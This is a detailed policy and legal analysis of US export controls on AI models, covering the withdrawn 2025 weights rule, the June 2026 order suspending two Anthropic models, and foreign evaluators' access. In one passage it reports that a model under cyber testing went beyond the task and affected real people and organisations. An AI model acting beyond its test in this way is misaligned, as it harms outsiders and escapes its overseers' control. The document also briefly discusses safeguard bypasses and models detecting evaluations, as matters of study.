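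Short-term fellows would have fared worst. Many people enter AI safety research through programmes that last a few months, and a three-month fellow is neither employed for a year nor on a long-term contract. There is a further difficulty if an outside charity pays the stipend and helps choose the project, because the definition lets an agency supply a contract worker only if the agency has no other role in the work.

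It is unclear how BIS would have treated applications for people who did not qualify. The regulation applied the presumption of denial to "end users" with headquarters outside the partner countries, which a student does not have. But BIS's introduction to the rule applied the presumption by destination, which would have counted against a student from India. In either case, a lab could have given the fellow an interface to the model or a smaller model to study, and most probably would have.

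### Eighteen months on the books

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave exporters until 15 May to comply and invited comments until the same date. By then it had logged 67 comments on the rule as a whole (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester who had led research at a medical AI company, was among those who objected to the threshold. He reproduced his comment in an online discussion of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* and called the regulation "misguided".

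Industry and allied governments protested more loudly, and seem to have objected mainly to the limits on chips. Two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The government soon added a planned repeal to its regulatory agenda.

The repeal took another 18 months, and until then 4E091 remained in the regulations. A decision not to enforce a rule doesn't change what the rule requires, and later officials can decide differently. A lab's lawyer who looked up model weights in early 2026 would have found a worldwide licence requirement in the official text and the agency's promise not to enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), said it was unclear which parts of the rule were still valid. It was mainly concerned about provisions that repeated older BIS guidance,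 which exporters could not safely assume had lapsed.

The uncertainty probably did little harm to safety research, because developers shared the weights of so few closed models above the threshold. It may have mattered more to a company deciding whether to lend its weights to an outside team. A company that was already reluctant had a legal reason to refuse, and outsiders could not tell whether it refused because of the law or its own preference.

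BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, in the rule that now restricts remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster noted that most of the 2025 framework was removed with it, including several licence exceptions. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS says the aim is to keep such companies from using American chips to train advanced models. It has therefore stopped trying to control finished models by general rule and has gone back to controlling the chips used to produce them. Singapore again faces restrictions, as one of five countries that BIS added to those needing a licence for advanced chips because of the risk that buyers would pass them on. Companies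 with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

Closed weights are again unlisted, so after the usual checks a developer can send them to most countries without a licence, unless BIS has told that developer it needs one.

### Would the threshold have caught the models of 2026?

BIS assumed that dangerous abilities would arrive with models trained on 10²⁶ operations. The best test of that assumption comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some that were more capable than any previous model. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better methods rather than more computing.

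If BIS had enforced 4E091 through 2026, the weights of most new Claude models would have fallen outside it. Anthropic could have sent them to Nairobi or São Paulo without a licence, though it probably would not have wanted to. Because developers had become more efficient, which BIS could not prevent, the control would have missed several of the models it was meant to cover.

This was only a partial failure, for two reasons. Kaplan said most models, not all, and a company's largest models are the most likely to cross the threshold. BIS's count could also have been higher than Anthropic's. If Anthropic trained a smaller model largely on unpublished text from a larger one, BIS would have added the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total, which might have put some Claude models above 10²⁶.

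Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models had typically been too high. Outsiders who studied these models closely could not tell whether a model was above the control's threshold. BIS would have had to trust developers to count and report their own operations honestly, or demand detailed records of how they trained each model.

The threshold could also only rise. The floor would have raised it as stronger models were published, but nothing in the entry lowered it when training became more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 2.8 × 10²⁵ by November 2026, less than Meta used for Llama in 2024. BIS would have had to keep lowering the number to control the same abilities. It said that it would consider better measures as they became available.

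There was still a reasonable case for counting operations, because developers set a computing budget before training and so can prepare if a model will exceed the threshold. Tests of dangerous abilities require a finished model, and experts may disagree about the results. A threshold therefore works better as a signal that officials should examine a model than as the only test of whether its weights may be exported. China's draft controls of October 2026 nevertheless include a similar threshold.

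Kaplan discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it the month before as a way for companies to slow down AI development together. Because it measures the result of training, it improves when a developer finds a better training method, even with the same amount of computing. But it does not reflect the second stage, in which developers use trial and error to teach a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Some of the abilities that most worry BIS, such as finding ways to break into computers, depend heavily on that stage.

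Neither man proposed loss as a test for export licences, and a regulator who used it would also have to trust the companies' own measurements. In June 2026 BIS avoided the problem by writing to Anthropic about two specific models rather than defining a class of dangerous ones.

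## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. BIS had never enforced its general control on model weights, so this was the first time the United States had used export law to restrict access to an AI model. The order went further than the weights control, which had allowed foreigners to send a model questions over the internet. The department lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether it was legal.

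### Eighteen days

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

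The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It was an is-informed letter, so it applied only to Anthropic. Lutnick required a licence to send either model abroad or to release it to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a briefing by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order.

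Anthropic could still lawfully serve Americans in the United States, but it had no way to check its users' nationality at short notice. A French engineer in Chicago who needed a licence might share a company account with an American colleague who did not. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the broader point that export enforcement depends on physical chokepoints, where officials can track goods by serial number, but a model used over the internet doesn't pass through any.

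| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers; Anthropic's foreign staff need a licence | No customers; Anthropic's foreign staff need a licence |
| 26 June | No change | Listed partners and their foreign employees; Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Licence requirement ends |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | A set of US organisations |

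Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, covered only Mythos 5. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners, as Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. He exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. So for four more days, a German engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards. This makes some sense if officials trusted a short list of users more than the safeguards on a public product.

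On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

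Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went back only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. Export law no longer required a licence to give foreign partners access, so any foreign partner still without Mythos 5 in July lacked it because of an understanding between Anthropic and officials.

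### The case for the order and the case against it

A report by Amazon researchers of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards triggered the order. In his letter, Lutnick gave the broader reason that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account: a trusted partner of both sides showed that the safeguards could fail, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. On this view, the order was a last resort. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company's response to the problem.

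Anthropic said that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent process. It argued that if officials withdrew every model with a flaw of this size, no leading developer could release anything.

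The two sides were partly using different standards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong argument under the first standard but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks the second standard deserves consideration because nobody can take back an ability that has spread. But that standard would cover nearly every advanced model, and the government did not put the others under the same order.

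The public evidence on the Amazon finding favours Anthropic. Much of it comes from the company's own tests, but Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says the government never raised this with it.

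Some observers suspected that the order was revenge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Her ruling makes the suspicion reasonable, but it concerned another department's decision and doesn't show why Lutnick acted.

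Officials' concern seems to have gone beyond Anthropic. That month, at the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic may have come first because it had described Mythos as too dangerous for wide release. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), thought the government had believed the company.

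### A provision for certain countries

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries or support their work.

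The second provision is an odd basis for a worldwide ban because it applies to only some countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* lists China, Russia and Venezuela among them. Lutnick required a licence for users from every foreign country, including Canada and Britain. He also did not explain what military intelligence work the models would support.

The best defence of the worldwide ban is that a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as a customer in Toronto, or pay a real customer there to pass on the model's answers. Export lawyers call this diversion, and § 744.22 covers it. But an American customer could pass on the answers just as easily, and Americans at home needed no licence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using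 that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

BIS normally uses these letters for narrower purposes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent them fairly regularly to American companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Public rules often follow such letters. The June letter named no suspect buyer, and the department ended the matter by negotiation.

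Section 4817 fits better because it concerns technologies rather than particular countries, but it has its own conditions. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that they said the section requires. They also asked which other models the department had tested against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

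The department can fairly cite the word "interim" in response to objections about public notice, since an emergency control would be useless if it had to wait for comments. But under the same section, officials must also consider how far other countries have developed a technology. If Anthropic's tests were right, a Chinese model could already do what had alarmed the officials.

It was also unclear exactly what the government was controlling. Technology under the EAR has to be information about some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. Mayer Brown thinks this may be the first time the department has treated a whole AI model as technology, as opposed to its weights or source code. The EAR do list "models" among the forms that technology can take, but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before AI models like Claude existed.

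BIS had more orderly options. Mayer Brown suggests the temporary category that BIS used for geospatial software in 2020. With a published entry there, every developer would have known which abilities worried the government. The 2025 entry for model weights was also still in the regulations, but it did not cover remote use.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When someone in London types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer reaches London. The government's case against ordinary users therefore depended on treating access to the running model as an export. BIS had considered similar services three times and concluded that access to them was not an export.

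In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered a question about companies that provide data storage and computing over the internet. The bureau replied, in DeButts's (2014) summary, that the service is not subject to the EAR as long as the provider does not itself export controlled software or technology. If a customer uses the service to send controlled files abroad, the provider is not the exporter, though it remains responsible for what it actually knows.

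The January 2011 opinion dealt with the provider's foreign technicians, who might see customers' controlled files while maintaining the network. BIS reasoned that the provider was not an exporter and so could not be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog thought this was a mistake, because anyone who gives a foreigner access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they export anything else. The opinion would not have helped Anthropic with its own engineers, because it covered only customers' files and those engineers work on Anthropic's own weights.

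The November 2014 opinion covers the service most like an AI chatbot, an online shop whose customers use all of a program's features in the cloud without downloading it. As Mayer Brown reads the opinion, BIS kept to its earlier view. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years. BIS can change its position because an advisory opinion is not a regulation, but it had not warned the industry that it would.

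The regulations also favour Anthropic. A deemed export requires a release, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not enough, because such access reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The EAR also exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it.

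The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation if they ask it enough questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that if the possibility of laborious reverse engineering doesn't make handing over object code a release, the possibility of laborious distillation shouldn't make answering a question a release. Distillation also depends on the number of questions, so limits on heavy users would address it more directly than a ban by nationality. An evaluator who sends a few thousand test questions is unlikely to be copying the model.

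Congress was already considering the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would amend the 2018 act to control remote access. Foreign entities would need a licence to use controlled items through a cloud network, as Bloomberg Government's *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Export Controls* (2026) explains. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August it was still before a Senate committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

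Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown infer from the bill that the House thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's later conduct is at least consistent with the inference. In November 2026 it restricted remote access to advanced chips by requiring a licence to supply the chips to a data centre.

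The government's case was stronger for foreign engineers who handle the model weights, because giving them that access is probably a release of the technology itself. A foreign engineer who only types questions into the finished model is in the same position as a customer. Lutnick did not distinguish between the two in his letter.

The Treasury Department already uses its sanctions power to restrict some cloud services for Russia, but that power may not suit AI models any better than export controls do. Congress has barred Treasury from using it against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

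If the safety lab in the earlier example had used Fable 5 in June 2026, neither its Indian student nor its evaluator in London could have queried the model unless Anthropic got a licence. The lab could still have published what it had already learned about the model, since Lutnick's order restricted access to the models but did not restrict findings about them.

### Whether an answer can be controlled technology

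A model's answers might be controlled even if access to the model is not. Just Security argued in late 2025 that the definitions of technology and technical data depend on what the information is for, not on whether a person or a model wrote it. If a model gives a user in China detailed instructions for making a controlled radar part, the answer crosses the border just as an engineer's email would. This theory avoids the question of whether technology was released, because the user clearly receives the answer.

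The EAR and ITAR exclude information that is already public, and models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers should be exempt. Just Security gives three reasons why others may not be. A model can combine scattered facts into information that no publication contains. ITAR recognises only certain channels of publication, so text from an ordinary website may not count as public. And a reply to one person is not itself a publication, even if anybody could have asked the same question.

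If an answer is controlled, the user can't be its exporter, because he is the recipient. Just Security concludes that the exporter is most likely the company that built the model and gave him access. Because civil liability is strict, the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering. An AI company would struggle to prevent unlicensed exports, because whether an answer needs a licence depends on the user's nationality and location, which he can lie about.

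The theory gives weak support to the June order. Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say which answers worried him or which controlled items they would help someone make. Rozenshtein thinks answers that help with cyberattacks could arguably count as technology. But the control on hacking technology has exceptions, and an exploit that a model writes for a private company in London would normally need no licence. If the concern was dangerous answers, a ban on every answer to every foreigner can be justified only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate those answers from the rest, and the facts on that point are disputed.

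The question is more pressing for safety researchers inside the lab, because a developer's unreleased models may be more capable than its public ones and may lack their safeguards, and foreign colleagues test them every day. If such a model produces controlled information for a foreign tester, the lab may make a deemed export without anyone noticing. Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, the lab would keep records of how staff use its internal models, screen the people with access and train them to recognise controlled material.

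The problem is worst in biology, because the stricter ITAR cover some biological agents and the technical data about them. According to an essay in Lawfare, even informal discussions with foreign colleagues about what a model could contribute to a biological weapon create difficulties. An evaluation team can't easily avoid such discussions, since it usually has to talk with an expert to judge how dangerous an answer is.

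### A lawsuit and a hearing

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its software developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion said it had lost the model at the centre of its development work and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Other models were available, but Legion argued that it could never make up the lost time because its business moved so fast.

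Legion asked the court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported its argument that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. The act limits court challenges to BIS, which would probably have made the case difficult. A claim that the department lacked this power had a better chance than a claim that it had used the power unwisely.

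No judge decided either point. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on. The same thing could happen again, because a company that loses access for two or three weeks is likely to get it back before a court can rule.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, answered questions about the order at a House budget hearing (S&P Global, 2026). He said the departments that review licence applications had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, because is-informed letters follow a different process. This partly answered the question the four House members had asked in June. He explained the usual practice for such letters but did not address the separate steps they had found in section 4817.

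Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would not confirm them. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and the government had evaluated the risk itself. When she asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers praised the original safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with a finding of serious risk in June, if CAISI made one. The two assessments may have addressed different questions, since a safeguard can be very good and still leave a risk that officials won't accept.

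An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement under which companies could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next company take part. In his most important answer for other developers, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The arrangement is still voluntary in law, but a company that declines to take part has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

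### What the shutdown did to research

Of all researchers, the order affected Anthropic's foreign staff most directly. For two weeks they needed a licence to use Mythos 5, and for 18 days they needed one to use Fable 5. This broke with earlier practice on chips, model weights and other emerging technology. A former official told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had exempted deemed exports from most of its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on American business. Neither of Anthropic's announcements gives the number of people affected or describes the work they had to put aside.

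*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that a ban on foreign nationals denies most engineers at American labs access to their own models. It cites a figure of up to 70 percent for the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading labs. That figure includes people with green cards or American citizenship, to whom the order did not apply, so the share who would need a licence must be smaller, though it could still be large.

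Rozenshtein warned at the time that an order like this might exclude some of the researchers who could fix the problem. Anthropic still fixed it during the ban, though the lockout may have slowed the work. It worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

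Outside researchers lost access whatever their nationality, because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. Anyone testing Fable 5 on 12 June had to stop or switch models until July. Governments lost access too. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes leaves governments with less shared evidence for a crisis. This is plausible, but Chatham House gives no example of an evaluation that the order interrupted.

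Anthropic's new classifier still affects users now that the ban has ended. Anthropic says it blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. People who use Fable 5 to look for flaws in their own software are likely to notice this most. No export rule requires the classifier, but Anthropic built it to resolve a dispute over an export order.

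Other claims about the effects were predictions. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. Rozenshtein thought a lasting control on weights would make it very hard for American companies to recruit abroad. The order lasted 18 days, so it is a poor test of either prediction.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also expect foreign customers to turn to models that the US government can't switch off. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have been developing the model before the order, so this shows how quickly a competitor can adapt its advertising, not that customers had switched. Researchers outside the United States still have a practical reason to prefer open weights, because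 once they have downloaded a copy, the government can't take it away in the middle of a study by sending the developer a letter.

The order may also discourage people from reporting flaws. One security researcher who had seen the Amazon work described it as defensive research, according to Hoefer. Yet it led to the withdrawal of a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Someone who finds another flaw might therefore hesitate to report it, especially a foreigner who could lose her own access or an employee whose company depends on the model. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant ways past its safeguards, so officials may hear of any that a researcher reports to the company. AI companies may also become warier of inviting outsiders to test their models.

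The effect could also be the opposite, since researchers who feel ignored by companies have now seen the government act on a report. But Amazon is an unusual case. It is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, and its chief executive could reportedly take the matter to senior officials. A doctoral student with the same finding would probably have sent it to the company and waited for a reply.

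Anthropic has tried to make the outcome of a report more predictable. It opened a programme for reporting ways past Fable 5's safeguards on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to collect reports of security flaws. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began drafting a scale of severity with four criteria:

- how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
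- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, so a researcher could expect the company to fix such a flaw quietly. She could not be sure the government would respond as quietly, because Lutnick did not adopt a scale like this when he lifted the order.

A fall in reports would be evidence that the shutdown had discouraged researchers, but the HackerOne programme began after the shutdown, so it has no earlier figures to compare. A researcher who decides not to report a flaw in an AI model is also unlikely to announce it. The evidence of harm is clearer in the dispute over hacking tools, because Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a contest in 2015 and publicly blamed export licensing.

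## Foreign evaluators' access to American models, 2023 to December 2026

Foreign institutes have needed a US export licence to test closed American models during only one period, 18 days in June 2026. At all other times, access has depended on the developer, which decides whether to share a model before release, which version to share and how much of its workings to show. BIS normally has no part in these decisions. In 2026 the US government also began asking to see new models first, on terms it has kept secret, so outsiders can no longer easily tell whether a company that refuses British evaluators access is following its own judgement or the US government's.

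### Britain's early access

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI has no legal power to demand a model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. No export rule prevented this testing, but Politico reported in April 2024 that several developers had yet to allow it.

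Access then improved. In June 2024 Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before launch, and the British institute shared its results with its American counterpart under an agreement the two governments had signed that spring. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute tested more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology.

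The British and American institutes tested two models together in late 2024, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests of hacking, biology and software development and compared the results with those of earlier models. On the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 and the new Claude solved 13. The best earlier model solved 14, which is too close to Claude's score to rank the two. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, Claude solved 36 percent, against 29 percent for the best earlier model. The American institute also tried publicly known tricks for getting past Claude's safeguards, and most of them worked. Both institutes warned that they had worked with limited time.

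AISI didn't need the weights for any of this because its staff sent tasks to models on the companies' servers and read the answers. Under BIS's advisory opinions, this was not an export.

Government testers later got more extensive access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that they had received systems at several stages of development, configurations it did not offer the public, and internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards and with data from the classifiers that screen requests. The remote-use opinions don't cover all of that. If Anthropic sent unpublished design information to London, that was an ordinary export of technology, but the technology was unlisted and needed no licence.

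In April 2026 AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI later tested Mythos 5 with the model's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off and internet access deliberately left on, as was AISI's usual practice at the time. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

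Remote access protects a model's weights but doesn't contain its actions. In a test of an AI agent, the model runs on the developer's servers and proposes commands, which the evaluator's own computers carry out. The evaluator's security therefore matters even if no file leaves the United States. A developer could reasonably ask any evaluator, foreign or American, about security before providing access to a model without safeguards.

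### The network's exercises

The ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes, including Kenya, have run three joint testing exercises since the network started in November 2024.

| Results | Models | Design | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | The American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of academic knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text, and performance in several languages | Small differences in how a team set up a test could change the score |
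| First half of 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to the models in ten languages, and both people and another AI model graded the answers | Safeguards were stronger in some languages than others, and the grading model sometimes disagreed with the human graders |
| Mid-2025 | Open-weight and closed models | Members tested AI agents for leaking sensitive information, assisting fraud and hacking | The lessons were mostly about how to run and grade such tests, since members did not set out to rank the models |

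In the first two exercises, every member could download the weights. Published weights are outside the EAR, so the institute in Nairobi was in the same legal position as the one in London. In the third, members accessed the closed models remotely. Neither 2025 report lists the American institute among the participants.

Institutes that want to compare methods need identical copies of a model with identical settings, and a developer can change a closed model without telling anyone. Open weights solve that problem whatever the law, so the use of open models does not show that export law drove the choice. Because they used open models, the exercises taught members little about the newest closed models, which governments worry about most and which few of the ten members have tested before release.

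AISI also makes its own agreements. Its blog lists one with Australia's institute in May 2026, on evaluation methods and sharing findings, and a joint statement with Germany at the end of June. Such partners can learn something about American models from AISI without asking an American company for access, unless AISI has promised the developer to keep that information confidential.

### Testing a model without its weights

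How much evaluators can learn remotely depends on what the developer's interface returns. If it returns only the final answer, they can measure whether a model solves a problem or refuses a request. If it also returns the model's written reasoning, they can look for signs that the model suspects a test, which matters because a model that behaves well only when tested is not safe. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, calls this reasoning a primary method for detecting such suspicion when evaluators can see it. The company also expects more capable models to hide their suspicion better. To check whether the written reasoning is honest, evaluators need access to the model's internal activations, which few developers offer to outsiders.

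A developer can run an evaluator's experiment for her, or invite her to its offices to use the weights. If she is British, giving her access to the weights in San Francisco is a deemed export to Britain, but it needs no licence while the weights are not on the export control list. These arrangements depend on trust, because the developer sees which questions she asks.

A secure enclave can keep secrets on both sides. It is a protected part of a processor whose memory stays encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't read what runs there. A test works like this:

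1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will put the test questions to the model and calculate a score.
2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed fingerprint of it.
3. Each side checks the fingerprint against the program it approved.
4. The developer then sends the key to its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the key to her encrypted questions.
5. The program decrypts both inside the enclave and releases only the score.

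OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried the method in a pilot with Anthropic and AISI, using harmless stand-ins for the model and the questions. The method is attractive for tests about biological weapons because AISI would prefer not to reveal its most dangerous questions to a company, which would in turn prefer not to share its weights with AISI.

The method suits a fixed set of questions better than open-ended research. Interpretability researchers often decide what to examine next only after seeing the last result. In an enclave, the developer must approve a new program for every change of plan, and may refuse to release detailed readings that could help someone reconstruct the weights. Agents are also hard to test this way because they need connections to other machines, and every connection is a possible leak. The fingerprint proves which program ran but not, by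 itself, that the developer supplied the model its customers will use.

The enclave's location can matter legally. If it is in Virginia, only a score crosses the border, but if it is in London, the developer has sent its weights abroad, and the EAR's encryption provision probably doesn't cover a running model. This makes little difference today because closed weights are not on the control list. If BIS put them back, the London enclave might need a licence for a test that the Virginia enclave could run without one.

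There is no settled standard for how much access is enough. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to request information and evaluate models, which AISI lacks. But RUSI says that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Companies may therefore give fuller access to a body that cannot penalise them than to one that can fine them, at least while they remain willing.

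### Britain asks for an exemption

Lutnick's order of 12 June to Anthropic made no exception for allies. British ministers and officials spent the following weekend pressing the White House to restore their country's access. One unnamed source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Neither government seems to have published the request.

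Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was worried about defence because armed forces now use the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity. Safety testing was a smaller part of the public argument. An exemption for Britain would have achieved little by itself, because Anthropic still had no quick way to tell which users were British. People close to the talks expected Trump to lift the order for everyone rather than favour one country, and his administration did so at the end of the month.

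### The voluntary framework

The White House's executive order of 2 June had already set out a voluntary way to get early access, a preview of up to 30 days. The law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *License to model* (2026) explains that the review would focus on advanced hacking skills and other national security risks. Officials would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order expressly creates no duty to get a licence or permission.

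The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered their models to the US institute, now CAISI, since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. The June order added what RUSI describes as a preview for the US government, ahead of every other trusted partner and every other country. The threshold that triggers the preview is classified.

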